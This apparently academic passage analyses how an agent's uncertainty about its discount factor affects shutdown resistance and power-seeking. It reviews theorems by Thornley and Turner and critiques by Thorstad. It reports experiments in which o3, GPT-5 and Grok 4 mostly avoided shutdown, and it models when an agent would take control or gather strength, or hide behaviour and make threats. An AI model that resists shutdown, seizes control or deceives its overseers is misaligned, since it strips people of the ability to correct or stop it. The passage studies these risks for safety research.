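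Saklakov also assumes that an agent should act at once or never. That is right for a known discount factor, but a mixture of factors can make a later date look best. If taking control loses the agent only one year's reward, the unsure agent today values acting now at 0.61 units and acting in three years at 0.85, because the impatient type gives less weight to a loss that comes later. If the doubt is about taste and the agent is naive, it will plan every year to act in three years and never do so, like the official who never builds her wall. If the factors are chances of surviving other dangers, the agent updates its estimate of those chances as it survives, and acts in year three as planned.

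Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general link between patience and shutdown that doesn't depend on a particular discount function. Thornley calls an agent patient about a trade if it would give up some utility e at an early step for a large enough gain at a later one, and would refuse an extra e early if it came with a large enough loss later. The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, that its preferences are transitive, and that the other available options don't affect how it ranks two prospects. It also assumes that the agent cares only about when it is shut down and its utility at each step.

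So for every trade about which the agent is patient, it would give up e early, either to prevent a later shutdown and collect the later gain or to cause a shutdown and avoid the later loss.

The proof compares shutdown with carrying on unchanged. If the agent likes carrying on at least as much as shutdown, it likes carrying on with the trade even more, so by transitivity it would make the early sacrifice to avoid shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, it also prefers shutdown to carrying on with more utility early and a large loss later, so it would give up the early utility to be shut down.

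In Thornley's example, an agent's job is to discover facts. If it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent will give up more facts to prevent shutdown.

Uncertainty about the discount factor affects how much an agent would give up to prevent a loss, but only if the loss is some way in the future. The table shows how many facts an agent would give up now to save 101 facts later, if each step is one year.

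| Discount factor | Loss at the next step | Loss in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 96.0 | 60.5 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 or 0.5, equally likely | 73.2 | 30.3 |
| 0.725 for certain | 73.2 | 4.1 |

Thornley considers training agents to be impatient as a partial remedy, but notes that impatient agents are also less useful. The last column suggests that such training may also make an agent impatient only on average, leaving some weight on a patient discount factor. That weight would determine how hard the agent resists a shutdown several steps away, and a designer who tested only its response to immediate shutdown would not detect it.

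The theorem also might not apply to an agent that doubts its discount rate if the agent cannot compare some prospects. Suppose it prefers one plan to another only if that plan is better under both discount factors. It would give up 50 facts to save 101 at the next step, because that trade is better under both. If the loss is ten steps away, the trade is better under one factor and worse under the other, so the agent has no preference. This removes its motive to resist a distant shutdown but not an immediate one, which is probably the one its operators care about most.

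### Being unsure of the horizon without wanting to extend it

An agent can plan for several possible lifetimes without trying to make its own longer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who built on Thornley's work to train such agents. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button to lengthen the game. The training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible given how long the game lasted, and for making each possible length equally likely.

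The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. In one of Thorstad's examples, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. A standard agent presses it to reach both coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length presses it half the time, no matter how many coins the longer game offers.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality is a serious drawback, since an agent that lives longer can often do more good. He compares it to the reasoning of a man who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be richer if he had not paid. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The objection is fair as a complaint about performance, but the purpose of the training is to make the agent disregard its influence over its own lifetime. The lost performance has to be weighed against what a patient agent would give up to stay switched on.

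Thorstad also disputes how much Thornley's results show about agents that people have asked to stop. Thornley's first theorem covers agents that can change the chance of a shutdown without giving anything up and do not mind doing so. If such an agent prefers staying on, it will reliably prevent the shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent asked to stop should treat the request as evidence that carrying on is more likely to end badly. He adds that if the agent cares at all about what people want, it will also dislike ignoring them. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to.

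Thornley answers that nobody can yet be confident that training has made such an aversion general or strong enough. An agent trained not to block a button may still hide its behaviour, make threats or build a decoy button, and a patient agent has more reason to look for such methods. The discount factor does matter here, because a mild dislike of disobedience, worth 5 units to the agent, outweighs the 2.2 units it could gain from taking control at a factor of 0.95, but not the 48.7 units it could gain at 0.99.

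Tests have not yet shown that language models resist shutdown because they are patient. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad reviews, thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind ran follow-up tests on three models and found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. A model could resist just to finish the next problem, so even a very short horizon would explain the results.

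### What "most reward functions" means

The best-known theorems about survival and power concern agents in general, whatever their goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers agents that follow the best policy in a known Markov decision process with finitely many states and a reward for each state. It defines an agent's power in a state as the reward the agent could obtain from there on, averaged over a range of possible reward functions and scaled to stay finite. An agent therefore has a lot of power in a state from which it could do well under many different goals.

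The claims about "most" reward functions are based on counting the ways to reassign a function's rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal, compared with another, if for every reward function it does better in at least as many of these reassignments as it does worse, so a tie is enough.

Suppose an agent can shut down, which puts it in state Z forever, or carry on to state A. It can stay in A or move on to B and stay there. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0, 4 and 5 a year to the three states.

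| Rewards of Z, A and B | Best choice at 0.95 | Best choice at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 0 | Shut down | Shut down |
| 5, 0, 4 | Shut down | Shut down |
| 4, 5, 0 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 4, 0, 5 | Carry on | Shut down |
| 0, 4, 5 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 0, 5, 4 | Carry on | Carry on |

Carrying on is the better choice in four of the six rows at a discount factor of 0.95, and in three at 0.5. The better choice differs only in the fourth row, where the agent has to spend a year in A without reward before it reaches B. Carrying on is better there if the factor is above 0.8. An agent that thinks both factors equally likely values shutting down at 40 units and carrying on at 46.4, so it carries on, as an agent sure of 0.95 would. An agent sure of the average factor, 0.725, would shut down because that is below 0.8.

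These theorems do not show that an optimal agent avoids shutdown under almost all reward functions, although Saklakov cites them for that claim. In the example, shutdown is best in a third of the cases even for the patient agent. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, find a larger majority in an example from the earlier paper, where avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least three-quarters of the reassignments. That result is for an agent that maximises its average reward per step, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1.

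### Which results depend on patience?

Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold at every discount factor, but they require a strict symmetry. Everything the agent could do after the less flexible action must have a copy, with the same timing but different states, among the things it could do after the more flexible one. The three-state example meets this condition because staying in A is a copy of staying in Z. Turner and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to satisfy in most environments.

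Their results about avoiding shutdown in more ordinary environments are proved for a discount factor of 1. At that value, only where the agent ends up matters, not how long it takes to get there. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final state, while staying alive gives access to thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore make staying alive the best choice, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

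At a discount factor of 0, this tendency can disappear. The agent cares only about its next reward, and if every state draws its reward independently from the same distribution, a next state that leads to many later options is no more likely to be the best choice than one that leads to few. Between these extremes the results are less complete. Turner and colleagues show that an action that gives the agent more power at a factor of 1 also does so at factors close enough to 1, but they leave open whether an action that tends to be optimal at 1 also tends to be optimal at those factors. The result about power doesn't settle this, because the action that gives more power isn't always the one that tends to be optimal. They describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

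The theorems that need a strict symmetry should also hold for an agent with a mixture of discount factors. Their proof swaps the rewards of matching states, and if those states come at the same dates, the swap works for any set of weights on the dates. Uncertainty alone does not make the results for a factor of 1 apply. If an agent's possible factors are 0.95 and 0.5, its long-run behaviour approaches that of an agent with a factor of 0.95, which may still be too impatient for those results to hold.

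A small probability of a much higher discount factor could make distant options relevant. If the agent gave a 1 percent probability to a factor of 0.9999 and split the rest equally between 0.95 and 0.5, the stream of one unit a year would be worth about 111 units, and 100 of them would come from the 1 percent. This agent would treat distant options almost as an agent that doesn't discount would, although it is 99 percent sure that its factor is 0.95 or lower. This again assumes that a unit of immediate reward means the same under every factor. The mixture also adds no information about which rewards the agent is likely to have.

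### A bias towards options is not a drive to take control

An agent can keep its options open without wanting power over anyone else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorems support a claim about shutdown and the range of goals an agent could pursue, whereas the worry is about agents that take control from humanity. An agent with many options, in Turner and colleagues' sense, might use them to help people or to save whales. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that a very patient agent would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

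Gallow doubts that even the bias towards options is simple. If an early action leaves more choices for later, more of the agent's possible plans begin with it, which favours the action. But those plans are also less predictable, and an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards leaving less to chance. Gallow does not know which bias is stronger in a given case. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

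A defender of the theorems can reply that people who hold an off switch threaten an agent's options, so taking the switch from them preserves those options. Saklakov's model follows this reasoning, but it lets the agent choose only between taking control and living with the risk of shutdown. In practice an agent could also lower that risk by being useful or explaining itself, which would usually take less effort. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an agent can want power without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it. States seek power too, but mostly do not try to destroy all their rivals, partly because they care somewhat about the people who live there.

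Thorstad's other objections are about counting states. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and all it can do there is something like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions make it best to enter. Designers could then make agents harmless by building them a Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is because an intelligent agent would recognize that the states are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

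This seems the strongest objection, because it shows that the result depends on how one divides the world into states. But it does not show that shutdown and survival are equally attractive. Unlike the states in Dreamland, the states a working agent can reach may differ in ways it cares about. Anyone using the theorems would have to argue directly that they do.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own rewards, not on reassigned versions of them. A person who values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have valued them the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of reassignments that favour crime, but does not make the person more likely to commit a crime.

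The same problem affects a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They consider a reward function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. If the discount factor is high enough, the function stops favouring shutdown when its reward for shutdown is swapped with its reward for some state the agent can always return to. They conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, assuming that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad replies that modern systems generalise from what they have learned, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

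Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that counting treats every reassignment equally, although some are more likely in practice, and that designers try to choose good rewards. They add that rewards that do not favour harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. Thorstad is right that the counts are not probabilities, but the comparison with a well-brought-up person does not give a probability either. The important question for a real system is how often its training goes wrong.

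### When a short horizon favours acting at once

Patience gives an agent a reason to accumulate resources. Suppose an agent can earn one unit a year from now on, or spend five years building up resources and then earn two units a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, building up is worth 31 units and earning immediately is worth 20. With a factor of 0.5, the values are 0.1 and 2. An agent that gives the two factors equal odds values building up at 15.5 and earning immediately at 11, so it accumulates. It would do so as long as it gave the higher factor a probability of at least about 15 percent. An agent certain that its factor was the average, 0.725, would start earning immediately.

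The impatient possibility can still determine the agent's choice if the prize is the same size under both discount factors. Suppose an agent with no pure time preference faces a yearly shutdown risk that is either 5 or 50 percent, with each equally likely. It can make one attempt to seize something worth 100 units, regardless of when it gets it. An attempt now has a 30 percent chance of success. If the agent first spends three years gathering strength, the chance rises to 55 percent, provided it is still running.

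| Yearly risk of shutdown | Attempt now | Attempt in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 47.2 |
| 50% | 30 | 6.9 |
| Either, equally likely | 30 | 27.0 |

The unsure agent tries now, even though it will probably fail and would do better to wait if the risk were 5 percent. If success instead brought one unit a year while the risk of shutdown continued, it would be worth 20 units at the 5 percent risk and only 2 at the higher risk. The safer case would then carry more weight in the decision, so the agent would wait.

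An uncertain deadline can also push an agent to act early. Suppose an agent receives one unit per period, and its last period is equally likely to be the present one or any of the next nine. It expects to receive 5.5 units. If it is still running five periods later, it expects only 3 from then on. As this expected total shrinks, the agent has less reason to protect itself, build up resources or delay a plan that takes only one step.
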